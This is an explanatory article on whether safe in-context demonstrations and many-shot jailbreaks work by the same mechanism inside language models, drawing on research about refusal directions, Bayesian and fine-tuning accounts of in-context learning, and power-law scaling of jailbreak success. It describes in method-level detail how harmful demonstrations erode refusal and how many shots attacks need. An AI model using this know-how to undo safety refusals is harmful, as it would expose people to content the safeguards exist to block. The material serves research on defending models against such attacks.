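# Do safe demonstrations and many-shot jailbreaks act on language models by the same mechanism?

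## Safe examples, harmful examples and what "the same mechanism" means

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour caused by examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. It affects safety as well as ordinary tasks. A few examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests can make a model refuse them more reliably, while a long run of examples of an assistant complying can make the same model stop refusing. These opposite effects could have separate causes inside the model, though some researchers model them as one mechanism working in two directions. Whether the mechanism is the same affects how far developers can rely on examples of refusal to counteract examples of compliance.

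### Learning from a prompt

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes a reply by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating. The context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Reading a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so an example in one conversation doesn't affect the next.

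*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, helped make this a standard way of using language models. Its "few-shot" prompts held as many examples as would fit in the context window, usually between ten and a hundred at the time. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo, Chile with Santiago and France with Paris, then ends with Egypt, should get the answer Cairo, even though the word "capital" never appears. An instruction to name Egypt's capital should get the same answer.

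A demonstration, or shot, is one example exchange (a request and a reply) placed in the prompt before the real request. In a safe demonstration the assistant refuses a harmful request, and in a harmful demonstration it complies. An experimenter can therefore, in principle, keep the requests fixed and change only the replies.

### Refusal and its traces inside the model

Models refuse because developers train them to. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published with GPT-5 in August 2025, says the company previously trained models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the prompt. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead penalised unsafe output and rewarded helpfulness within that limit, so the model may give part of an answer, or decline and suggest something safer. Most studies of demonstrations still classify responses as either compliance or refusal. They usually report the attack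 success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answered, according to a judge that is often another language model.

Researchers record a model's activations to study how it produces its replies. Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token position. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running total, called the residual stream, which goes on to the next layer. In a standard transformer, only attention heads move information between positions, so a demonstration can influence the reply only through them.

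Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in this running total. They averaged a model's activations over a set of harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

*r* = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

The difference *r* is the refusal direction. Adding *r* to the activations of chat models of that time made them refuse harmless requests. Removing the part of every activation that lay along *r* sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests.

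A steering vector is any vector that researchers add to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely, and *r* can serve as one. If *x* is the activation and *d* the steering vector, steering replaces *x* with *x* + *m·d*, where *m* sets the strength and a negative *m* reverses the direction. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that adding the same *m·d* can have different results in different prompts, because later layers process the altered activation.

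In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared many kinds of refusal, from safety refusals to replies that a question is too incomplete to answer, and found that they correspond to distinct directions. Steering along any of these directions raised the refusal rate in much the same way, and the choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused. A single refusal direction can therefore still be used to measure refusal, but it is a poor guide to how many separate processes contribute to it.

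### The paired attack and defence, and the many-shot jailbreak

In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed both an attack and a defence. Their in-context attack puts a few harmful demonstrations before the target request. Their in-context defence puts safe demonstrations before the user's request to make refusal more likely. The demonstrations need not match the request in topic, because they are meant to shift the model's general readiness to comply rather than teach one task, as the usual few-shot prompt does. Wei and colleagues also gave a single mathematical account of both methods, in which demonstrations make either a harmful or a safe way of responding more likely.

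A many-shot jailbreak is a prompt with dozens or hundreds of harmful demonstrations that leads a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), by a large group centred on the AI company Anthropic, introduced it as an extension of earlier few-shot attacks. Longer context windows had made room for the extra demonstrations. According to the paper, windows grew over the course of 2023 from around 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay and too short for hundreds of full exchanges, to as many as 10 million. Very long windows have since become ordinary. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave the maximum as 1 million tokens for Anthropic's Claude models and 1.05 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The same growth makes room for more safe demonstrations, though a developer would have to pay for them with every request.

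Anil and colleagues suspected that the many-shot jailbreak uses the same mechanism as in-context learning in general, because ordinary tasks and the jailbreak follow curves of similar shape. They reasoned that, if so, the vulnerability may be hard to remove without damaging the useful ability to learn from context. Their hypothesis links harmful demonstrations to demonstrations in general. Extending it to safe demonstrations is a natural further step that needs its own evidence.

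### Same process, same representation, same components

Saying that safe demonstrations and many-shot jailbreaks work by "the same mechanism" could mean that they share a learning process, a representation or a set of components. Evidence that they share one of these is often weak evidence that they share the others.

The claim that both kinds of demonstration act by the **same learning process** is about behaviour. It means that they follow one law and trade off against each other. Such a law is conveniently written in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite. Even odds correspond to log-odds of zero, and the log-odds of compliance are negative when refusal is more likely. By Bayes' rule, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor, which adds a term to the log-odds. If demonstrations act like evidence, a harmful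 one adds to the log-odds of compliance and a safe one subtracts from them.

If safe and harmful demonstrations act by the same mechanism, one safe demonstration need not offset exactly one harmful one, but the ratio must be stable. The crossover point is the number of harmful demonstrations at which compliance becomes more likely than refusal. Safe demonstrations should raise it by an amount we can calculate from how each kind acts alone.

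The two kinds should also produce curves of the same family. Anil and colleagues measure loss, the negative log-probability of a harmful reply, and fit it with a power law in the number of shots *n*. In its simplest form this is

loss = *C* · *n*^(−*α*)

On a log-log plot, the formula gives a straight line. Its intercept, the starting level, depends on *C*, and its slope, the rate at which further shots lower the loss, depends on *α*. If safe demonstrations followed the same law, we would expect a similar line, with the loss on refusals in place of the loss on harmful replies.

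**Same representation.** Here the claim is that the two sorts of demonstration move activations along one axis in opposite directions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, come close to stating it outright. They write the shift in a harmful request's activation, Δ*Z*, as a sum:

Δ*Z* ≈ Δ*Z*(harmful) + Δ*Z*(safe)

They describe the safe term as a correction that pulls the activation back to where the model refuses. Any two vectors can be added, even two at right angles, so the sum alone does little to support this description. Δ*Z*(safe) must also point roughly opposite to Δ*Z*(harmful), which means their cosine similarity should be near −1. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites.

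The claim that safe and harmful examples act by the same mechanism is informative only if it holds in layers before the output, and only if a shared axis accounts for most of the change in the model's activations there. At the output, any two influences with opposite effects on refusal will push in opposite directions, because one raises the probability of a refusal's opening words and the other lowers it.

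A claim that the two share a mechanism also has to specify the axis. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model will refuse it. They read harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the last token of the whole prompt. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer when asked whether the request could cause harm, while steering along the refusal direction generally did not. So harmful demonstrations might suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, and safe demonstrations might work by making the model represent the request as more harmful. In that case, the two kinds of demonstration would shift replies in opposite directions but move activations along different axes.

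"The same mechanism" could mean **the same components**: the same attention heads produce the effects of both safe and harmful demonstrations, so disabling the heads behind one effect would also disable the other. To test this, researchers find the heads that matter most for one kind of demonstration, switch off their output, and measure what happens to the other kind. They also need to disable randomly chosen heads for comparison, because damage anywhere may disturb a model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) made this comparison for a related question. Disabling a few selected heads weakened a signal common to two kinds of refusal more than disabling random heads did. The paper describes this result as short of a full causal account.

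There is some reason to expect that the two effects share attention heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) described heads that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, these heads make B more likely after the next A. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads that help carry information about the task shown in a set of examples, many of which attend most strongly to the examples' answers. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats the two types as distinct but correlated. A head of either type could plausibly pass on whatever the assistant did in the examples, whether it refused or complied. Finding that disabling such heads removed both effects would therefore be ambiguous. If it also ruined the capital-city task, the two effects would share components only in the sense that all in-context learning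 does.

### One law, separate machinery

An invented model shows how the learning process can be the same when the representation and the components are not. Let *h* be the number of harmful demonstrations in the prompt and *s* the number of safe ones, and suppose that

log-odds of compliance = −4 + 0.1*h* − *s*

With no safe demonstrations, the odds are even at *h* = 40. One safe demonstration moves that point to *h* = 50, and two move it to *h* = 60. Ten harmful demonstrations always offset one safe one, so an observer who saw only the replies could reasonably conclude that a single process produced them.

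Now suppose that one group of heads responds to harmful demonstrations and writes along a direction *u*, while a different group responds to safe demonstrations and writes along *v*, at right angles to *u*. A later layer subtracts the amount along *v* from the amount along *u*. The law of behaviour would be the same, but activations recorded before that layer would show two unrelated movements. Disabling the heads that write along *u* would stop the many-shot jailbreak and not affect the in-context defence.

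Both kinds of separation have precedents in real models. Davidson and colleagues found that examples and instructions for the same task, such as naming capitals, rely mostly on different attention heads. This evidence is only suggestive, because safe and harmful demonstrations resemble each other in form far more than an example resembles an instruction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found a matching refusal representation in models with attention and models without attention heads, so a common representation does not require common parts. However, that comparison is between different models, while the question about demonstrations concerns two effects within one model.

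### The view that content matters less

All of this assumes that demonstrations affect the model through their content. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) dispute this for many-shot jailbreaks in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, arguing that the length of the context matters more than the content of the examples.

Position is another candidate. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved the same demonstrations to different places in a prompt and found that this changed the answers on ordinary tasks. A study that puts safe demonstrations close to the request and harmful ones far from it may therefore attribute an effect of placement to content. Format could also contribute, because a long series of answered questions sets up a pattern that favours answering the next one, whatever the earlier ones were about.

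These explanations are testable. If harmful demonstrations weaken refusal through their length, position or format, neutral text that matches them in all three should weaken it about as much. Length does not easily explain the in-context defence, though, because that defence uses only a few demonstrations. If length did turn out to drive the many-shot jailbreak, the two effects would have different causes, and safe demonstrations would be counteracting something other than what the model learns from the harmful ones.

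## Two theories that treat both effects as one process

Two theories explain how demonstrations could act through their content, and each uses one formula for both refusal and compliance. The Bayesian theory treats a demonstration as evidence about what kind of reply comes next. The fine-tuning theory treats it as brief training whose effect lasts only as long as the prompt. The theories make different predictions about prompts that contain both safe and harmful demonstrations.

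### Demonstrations as evidence

Wei and colleagues begin by splitting a model's replies into two sources, a harmful one, *P*(H), and a safe one, *P*(S). The model is a mixture of them:

*P* = *λ* · *P*(H) + (1 − *λ*) · *P*(S)

Here *λ* is the weight of the harmful source before any demonstrations, and safety training makes it small. The split is a modelling device and doesn't require two separate parts inside the network.

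By Bayes' rule, the weight shifts towards whichever source makes the prompt so far more probable. Wei and colleagues make three assumptions that let them calculate the shift:

- Both sources give every request the same probability, so only the replies carry evidence.
- Each source ignores the earlier conversation. Demonstrations can change the balance between the sources, but they can't change how either source would answer.
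- The sources are distinguishable. The harmful source's most probable reply to a harmful request is more than *e*^Δ times as probable under that source as under the safe one. The safe source's most probable reply favours the safe source by more than the same factor.

Each harmful demonstration then multiplies the odds in favour of the harmful source by at least *e*^Δ, and *k* of them multiply the odds by at least *e*^(*k*Δ). Wei and colleagues score the harmfulness of a reply from 0 to 1. They prove that after *k* harmful demonstrations the model's expected score is within (2/*λ*) · *e*^(−*k*Δ) of the score of the harmful source alone. If we want that gap to be no larger than *ε*, solving for *k* gives their theorem:

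*k* ≥ (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/*λ*) + ln(1/*ε*))

For safe demonstrations the target is the score of the safe source, and 1 − *λ* takes the place of *λ*:

*k* ≥ (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − *λ*)) + ln(1/*ε*))

Suppose *λ* = 0.01, *ε* = 0.05 and Δ = 1. For harmful demonstrations, the sum is 0.69 + 4.61 + 3.00 = 8.30, so nine are enough. For safe ones, it is 0.69 + 0.01 + 3.00 = 3.70, so four are enough. The whole difference comes from the starting weight, because the theorem uses the same Δ for both kinds. Wei and colleagues offer this as a reason their defence needed only one or two demonstrations while their attack needed more.

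That explanation is weaker than it looks, because the theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, which may be more than the model needs. In this example the harmful source starts with a weight of only 1%, so the model's expected score is already within 0.01 of the safe source's and meets the target of 0.05 without any safe demonstrations. The formula gives four only because its bound is loose. Safe demonstrations are useful only when something else has already weakened refusal, and Wei and colleagues did test their defence against attacks that had done so. If an attack had raised the harmful source's weight to 0.6, the same formula would give five safe demonstrations, and the small value of *λ* in the untouched model would no longer help.

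### What the theory predicts for a mixed prompt

Wei and colleagues don't derive a formula for prompts that hold both kinds of demonstration, but one follows from their assumptions if we treat Δ as the exact strength of each demonstration rather than a minimum. With *h* harmful and *s* safe demonstrations, the evidence adds up to

log-odds of harm = ln(*λ*/(1 − *λ*)) + Δ · (*h* − *s*)

Only the difference between the numbers of harmful and safe demonstrations matters, not their order, because a sum is the same in any order. With *λ* = 0.01 and Δ = 1, the starting log-odds are −4.6, so the crossover point is at five harmful demonstrations, and each safe demonstration raises it by one. A prompt with 105 harmful and 100 safe demonstrations should have the same effect as one with only five harmful demonstrations.

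The least certain part of this account is that one safe demonstration exactly cancels one harmful one. Wei and colleagues assume only that the evidence from each kind of reply exceeds the same minimum Δ, so a refusal could be much stronger or much weaker evidence than a compliant answer. If the strengths are Δ(H) and Δ(S), the last term becomes Δ(H) · *h* − Δ(S) · *s*. The ratio at which the two kinds of demonstration offset each other would still be fixed, as a shared learning process requires. Other researchers have since fitted similar Bayesian laws to measured shot counts and extended them to include steering vectors.

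A fixed exchange rate also depends on there being just two sources. A Bayesian learner could instead consider every possible rate of compliance from 0% to 100% and use the demonstrations to estimate it. With a standard choice of starting beliefs, known as a beta prior, its prediction is

probability of compliance = (*h* + *a*)/(*h* + *s* + *a* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* act like imaginary demonstrations that it saw beforehand. Setting *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 9.9 gives the same starting probability of 1%. This learner is just as Bayesian, and it also ignores order, but it responds to the proportion of harmful demonstrations:

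| Harmful | Safe | Two sources | Every rate possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 60% | 34% |
| 10 | 5 | 60% | 40% |
| 105 | 100 | 60% | 49% |
| 100 | 50 | almost 100% | 63% |

(The figures for two sources assume that the harmful source always complies and the safe one never does.)

The two learners also differ when all the demonstrations are harmful. With two sources, the loss on a harmful reply eventually falls exponentially as demonstrations accumulate. When every rate is possible, the loss eventually falls in proportion to 1/*h*, a power law of the kind Anil and colleagues fitted to many-shot jailbreaks. So an experiment showing that the difference in counts doesn't predict behaviour would count against Wei and colleagues' mixture, but some other Bayesian account could survive.

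### Do language models update like Bayesians?

Both versions assume that a language model combines evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The mathematical support for this assumption is limited. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) discusses a 2022 proof by Xie and colleagues that an ideal predictor can learn from its context by implicit Bayesian inference. The proof applies to a predictor trained on a particular kind of artificial data, under assumptions about how distinguishable the tasks are. It doesn't establish that a language model does the same with an arbitrary prompt in ordinary language.

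Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the idea through two conditions. One is exchangeability, which means that the order of examples drawn independently from the same source shouldn't affect the prediction. The other is the martingale property, which exchangeability implies. Suppose a model is given 50 coin flips and puts the chance of heads at 70%. If it then generates more flips itself and predicts again, its predictions should still average 70%, because it has received no new information. A model that violates the martingale property can't be exchangeable, so it can't be doing Bayesian inference on such data.

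Falck and colleagues gave models including Llama-2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sequences of coin flips and random numbers, and an invented medical task written in ordinary language. After seeing 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 often did not. When they generated 100 more, the models often fell outside that range. Models also departed from Bayesian behavior in the other two tasks, and Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

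The failure of exchangeability is the more serious problem for the mixed-prompt formula. If order affects predictions about coin flips, there's little reason to expect a mix of safe and harmful demonstrations to have the same effect in any order.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) give the fullest reply in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that language models aren't exact Bayesian predictors, but argue that the size of the error matters more than its existence. They measured how many more bits a model needs to encode the next symbol than a Bayesian predictor does. After 256 examples of a two-way choice, the excess was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter one. They had blended in a small uniform probability to prevent extreme scores. Their Bayesian predictor for this task considered every possible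 rate, so the close match doesn't specifically support the two-source mixture.

Chlon and colleagues also traced the order effects to positional encoding, the information a model receives about each token's position in the text. When they restarted the position numbers inside each example, the variation between orderings fell by a factor of about 21 in their prediction task. Small transformers they trained without positional encoding showed essentially no variation. They also proved that the average excess for a single ordering equals the excess that remains after averaging the predictions over many orderings, plus the additional excess from relying on just one.

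A Bayesian formula might therefore describe the effects of safe and harmful demonstrations well on average over many shuffled prompts, even though it fails for individual ones. But the order of a real prompt depends on who wrote which part. A developer's safe demonstrations usually come before anything the user adds, and we can learn little about that case by averaging over orderings that never occur.

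More recent tests give mixed support. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, whereas in Falck and colleagues' coin-flip experiments, departures from the martingale property appeared in the longer sequences. Settling is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it, and the result may not apply to demonstrations written by someone else, since the model was reading its own answers.

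Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared the stated beliefs of models including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with the correct Bayesian answer as evidence accumulated. Without a reasoning step before the answer, all the models violated Bayes' rule. With one, the newer models came close to the exact answer in a task where the prompt gave all the probabilities they needed. But a model that can deliberately apply Bayes' rule when asked may not use it to weigh demonstrations when deciding whether to refuse, so the tests without reasoning are probably the better guide to what demonstrations do on their own.

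### Demonstrations as temporary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a chosen set of examples, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the loss. Fine-tuning on refusals makes a model refuse more, and on compliant answers, less. If demonstrations act like fine-tuning, the in-context defence and the many-shot jailbreak would be the same process applied to different examples.

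Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give this comparison an exact form. In one layer of a transformer, let *W* be the matrix of weights that the feed-forward network first applies to the attention output. Let *A*(*x*) be the attention output at token *x* when there is no context, and *A*(*C*, *x*) the output at the same token when the context *C* comes before it. Dherin and colleagues looked for a change in the weights, Δ*W*, that would have the same effect as the context:

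(*W* + Δ*W*) · *A*(*x*) = *W* · *A*(*C*, *x*)

The smallest change that satisfies this is

Δ*W* = *W* · (*A*(*C*, *x*) − *A*(*x*)) · *A*(*x*)ᵀ / ‖*A*(*x*)‖²

The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and the denominator is the squared length of *A*(*x*). A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind of change to a matrix. This update changes how *W* treats inputs that lie along *A*(*x*) but not inputs at right angles to it. The formula describes a different calculation that would give the same output as the model, which never carries out the update itself. In a 10-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, Dherin and colleagues found that the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

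Adding context one token at a time produces a series of such updates, and Dherin and colleagues show that each can be written as a step of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this is partly algebra, since any series of changes to a matrix can be written that way with a suitable loss for each step. The result holds for every prompt, including one with no examples, and for every setting of the weights, including the random values a network has before training. Safe and harmful demonstrations therefore both fit the formula, but so does any other text. To show that they share a more specific mechanism, we would need to know that their updates resemble fine-tuning on refusal and on compliance, respectively, and that the updates oppose each other.

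Dherin and colleagues show that a transformer with simplified attention and specially chosen weights exactly reproduces one step of gradient descent on a regression problem. They also trained a transformer on regression problems and compared its implicit updates with real fine-tuning on the same examples. The two kinds of update reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. None of these experiments involved a chat model or a refusal.

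The formula also weakens the comparison between demonstrations and training examples. Δ*W* depends on *x*, so the same demonstrations imply a different update at each token of the request and the reply, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for everything that follows. Dherin and colleagues approximated the many updates with a single fixed one, but tested this only on regression in a one-layer model.

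### Order under gradient descent

Another objection to this theory concerns the order of examples. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) points out that ordinary gradient descent averages the loss over all the examples before it takes a step, so their order can't matter. In-context learning is sensitive to order, which the paper confirmed by shuffling eight demonstrations given to LLaMA-7B. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) replies that the mismatch is easy to reduce by comparing in-context learning with training on one example after another.

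The training-in-sequence theory makes a definite prediction about mixed prompts, illustrated here with a toy learner that comes from none of these papers. Let *p* be the learner's current probability of complying. Training on a harmful demonstration by gradient descent raises its log-odds of compliance by *η* · (1 − *p*), where *η* is the learning rate, and training on a safe one lowers them by *η* · *p*. The learner therefore changes most when it gave the demonstrated response a low probability.

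If the probability of compliance starts at *p* = 0.01 and *η* = 1, ten harmful demonstrations raise it to 83%. Adding one safe demonstration before them still gives 83%, because refusal already had a probability of 99% and the safe demonstration barely changes it. Adding the safe demonstration after them instead lowers the probability of compliance to 68%. Under the two-source Bayesian formula with Δ = 1, the same eleven demonstrations give 99% in either order.

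An experiment could therefore separate the theories by moving a safe demonstration from the beginning of a prompt to the end. A larger effect at the end would count against the Bayesian sum. It wouldn't establish that fine-tuning is the right analogy, because a model that simply gives more weight to recent text would show the same effect.

### Testing the derivation for many-shot jailbreaks

Chen and colleagues apply the fine-tuning theory directly to safe and harmful demonstrations. In their account, harmful demonstrations act like fine-tuning on harmful answers, and the safe term in their sum is a training step in the opposite direction. Their derivation takes the activation *Z* that the model computes for the target request and estimates how *N* harmful demonstrations change it:

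Δ*Z* ≈ −(*η*/*N*) · (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)

Each *g* stands for the effect on *Z* of one demonstration's gradient, and the last of them belongs to demonstration *N*.

The derivation assumes much of what it is meant to prove. Chen and colleagues define the new activation as the one the model would have after a step of gradient descent on the harmful examples, and then approximate that step. This shows what a small amount of fine-tuning would do to the activation, but not that reading the examples does the same thing. They rely on a theorem by Dherin and colleagues for that link, but the loss in the theorem is an algebraic construction that changes with each token, and nothing in the theorem identifies it with the loss on harmful answers. Chen and colleagues also cite *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* in support of the comparison, although that paper argues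 against it.

Even if we grant the link, the formula doesn't explain why a jailbreak gets stronger with more demonstrations, because it divides the sum of their effects by *N*. If each demonstration's effect is close to some typical value *g*, the activation shifts by about −*η* · *g* whether there is one demonstration or a hundred. More demonstrations would make the direction of the shift steadier but wouldn't make the shift larger. Chen and colleagues' equation for actual fine-tuning has a sum in place of the average, so its shift does grow with *N*. For the averaged shift to grow, *η* would have to increase with the number of demonstrations, and the derivation gives no reason why it should. A large *η* would also undermine the approximation, which holds only for small steps.

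Growth could come from attention instead. In standard attention, all the earlier positions share a fixed total. Suppose that each demonstration attracts one unit of attention and the rest of the prompt attracts ten. One demonstration then gets 9% of the total, ten get 50% and a hundred get 91%. The effect would therefore grow quickly at first and then level off, without gradient descent. But harmful demonstrations would also take attention away from safe ones, so the effect of a safe demonstration would depend on how many harmful ones were present. The separate contributions that Chen and colleagues add together would no longer be independent.

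Chen and colleagues' explanation of why one safe demonstration can outweigh many harmful ones has a similar gap. They argue that safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region of activation space, so a single refusal produces an unusually large gradient. They don't measure the gradients, and the toy learner suggests the opposite. When a model already refuses 99% of the time, another refusal produces a step of 0.01, while a compliant answer produces a step of 0.99. A safe demonstration produces a large step only after harmful ones have made refusal unlikely. Their approximation can't represent this change in step size because it calculates every gradient at the model's original weights.

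The models Chen and colleagues study are causal, so the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The most basic fault in their theory is the claim that a safe demonstration placed after the target request cancels the harmful shift in the activation at that request. The safe term in their sum must therefore be exactly zero at every token of the request, and the harmful shift there stays as it was.

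The defence did sharply reduce the success of attacks in tests, so the safe demonstration must be acting somewhere else. The obvious place is the last position before the reply begins, where attention can draw on the harmful demonstrations, the request and the safe demonstration. Researchers could test whether the two effects cancel there by recording the activation with each kind of demonstration alone and then with both. Even a clear cancellation would need careful interpretation, because the model might just be repeating the refusal it has read.

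## How each effect grows with the number of examples

If safe and harmful demonstrations act by the same learning process, their effects should follow the same kind of curve as the number of examples grows. Researchers have measured the effect of harmful demonstrations with up to hundreds of examples, but that of safe demonstrations with only a few, so most of what we can say about how the safe effect grows is inference.

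### The power law for harmful demonstrations

Anil and colleagues made the first detailed measurement, mostly on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. They put *n* harmful demonstrations before a new request and recorded the model's loss on a harmful reply to it, averaged over many requests. Loss is a more sensitive measure than attack success rate, because it registers a change even when the model would still almost never give the harmful reply. The full form of their power law has one more term than the simple version:

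loss = *C* · *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

The loss approaches *K* but never goes below it. When *K* is positive, the line on the log-log plot gradually flattens. The law held for up to hundreds of demonstrations. Five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0 in tasks where 256 worked consistently, and on malicious requests the share of harmful replies did not plateau even in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens.

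Six ordinary tasks, including trivia and commonsense questions, gave curves of the same form. The slopes were also steeper for larger models in the Claude 2.0 family, as we would expect if the jailbreak relies on a general ability to learn from context.

Changes to the intercept and the slope have very different consequences for safety. Suppose that *K* = 0, *α* = 0.3, and a jailbreak needs 50 shots to lower the loss enough for the model to comply. If training doubles *C*, reaching the same loss takes 2^(1/0.3), or about 10, times as many shots. This is an improvement, but the 500 or so shots still fit in a modern context window. If training instead halves *α* and leaves *C* unchanged, the attack needs 50², or 2,500, shots, and if training reduces *α* to zero, no number of shots is enough.

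### What fine-tuning did to each side

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning, mainly raised the intercept and didn't reduce the slope. To target the jailbreak itself, they then fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations, and tested it with up to 30. The intercept rose again and the slope hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts had the same result.

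They also tested the fine-tuned models on prompts full of benign examples, in which the assistant behaves well. The slope for these prompts fell to zero as training went on, so further benign examples no longer made a benign reply more likely. These tests come closest to showing how the effect of safe demonstrations changes over many examples, but they aren't an exact match, because benign examples can include helpful answers to harmless questions as well as refusals.

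Training stopped the model from learning more from good examples, but the model still learned from bad ones as fast as before. At face value, a single learning process shouldn't produce this asymmetry. If one rate governed learning from both kinds of example, training should have changed it for both or for neither.

However, the same law could produce a steep loss curve for harmful demonstrations and a flat one for safe demonstrations, because how far the loss can fall depends on the starting probability. Suppose that, in the two-source Bayesian formula from the previous section, the harmful source starts at 1% and each demonstration has strength Δ = 1. Five harmful demonstrations raise the probability of choosing the harmful source to 60%, and the loss on that choice falls from 4.6 to 0.5. Five safe demonstrations move the log-odds equally far in the other direction, but the safe source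 started at 99%, so the loss on choosing it falls only from 0.01 to almost nothing. The measured loss also covers the wording of the whole reply, which would hide such a small change.

Anil and colleagues say that the fine-tuned network had learned the distribution of benign answers. Before the slope vanished, then, some of the benefit of the benign examples may have come from showing the model how such answers are worded, rather than from making it more likely to refuse. To separate these effects, an experiment would need to measure the log-odds of refusing, starting from a point where refusal isn't already nearly certain.

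### A result that goes the other way

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, confirmed the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but found that fine-tuning can flatten the slope. They trained the model on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot jailbreaks that end in a proper reply, ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles. In a test where the demonstrations show the assistant insulting the user, fine-tuning changed the slope from −0.013 to +0.001, so extra shots no longer helped the attack. On one set of harmful questions with 48 shots, judges approved of 98% of the fine-tuned model's replies, compared with about 55% before.

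The fine-tuned model could still learn from context. Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether it could infer from up to 64 examples, without instructions, that it should label the digits of a sequence as odd or even. It did as well as the original model. This weakens the argument that the jailbreak can't be removed without damaging in-context learning, since fine-tuning made the jailbreak much less effective and the model could still learn this task. The jailbreak and in-context learning could still share a mechanism if the model had learned to recognise misbehaviour in the examples and ignore it.

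Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their disagreement with Anil and colleagues to their own training data, which contained jailbreaks in more varied formats. The length of the training prompts may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on jailbreaks as long as the longest ones they tested, so their model may have learned to resist prompts of familiar length. On one set of harmful questions the slope remained negative, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that jailbreaks would begin to work again at about 256 shots, several times more than the model's context window could hold.

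So the slope on harmful examples isn't a fixed property of language models. A difference between it and the slope on safe examples may therefore reflect how developers trained a model more than how the model learns from context.

### Several laws fit the same curve

The power law is a description of the data, and Anil and colleagues chose it because it fitted. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, instead derived a curve from Bayes' rule and compared it with the power law. Their model has a set of possible tasks, each with a prior probability, and every demonstration shifts belief towards the tasks that best predict it. With two tasks, the probability of the demonstrated kind of reply after *n* demonstrations is

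(*ρ* · *p*^(*κn*+1) + (1 − *ρ*) · *q*^(*κn*+1)) / (*ρ* · *p*^(*κn*) + (1 − *ρ*) · *q*^(*κn*))

Here *ρ* is the prior probability of the demonstrated task, *p* is the probability of the reply under that task, and *q* is its probability under the other task. The efficiency *κ* lets a demonstration count for more or less than one full update.

With *ρ* = 0.01, *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.1 and *κ* = 1, the probability is 11% with no demonstrations, then 17%, 46% and 80% after one, two and three. If safety training cuts *ρ* to 0.001, the same rise happens about one demonstration later. If *κ* were 0.1, the delay would be about ten demonstrations. Reducing the prior under this law therefore adds a fixed number of demonstrations to what an attack needs, whereas raising the intercept under the power law multiplies that number. A developer would forecast very different amounts of protection from the same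 training depending on which law they used.

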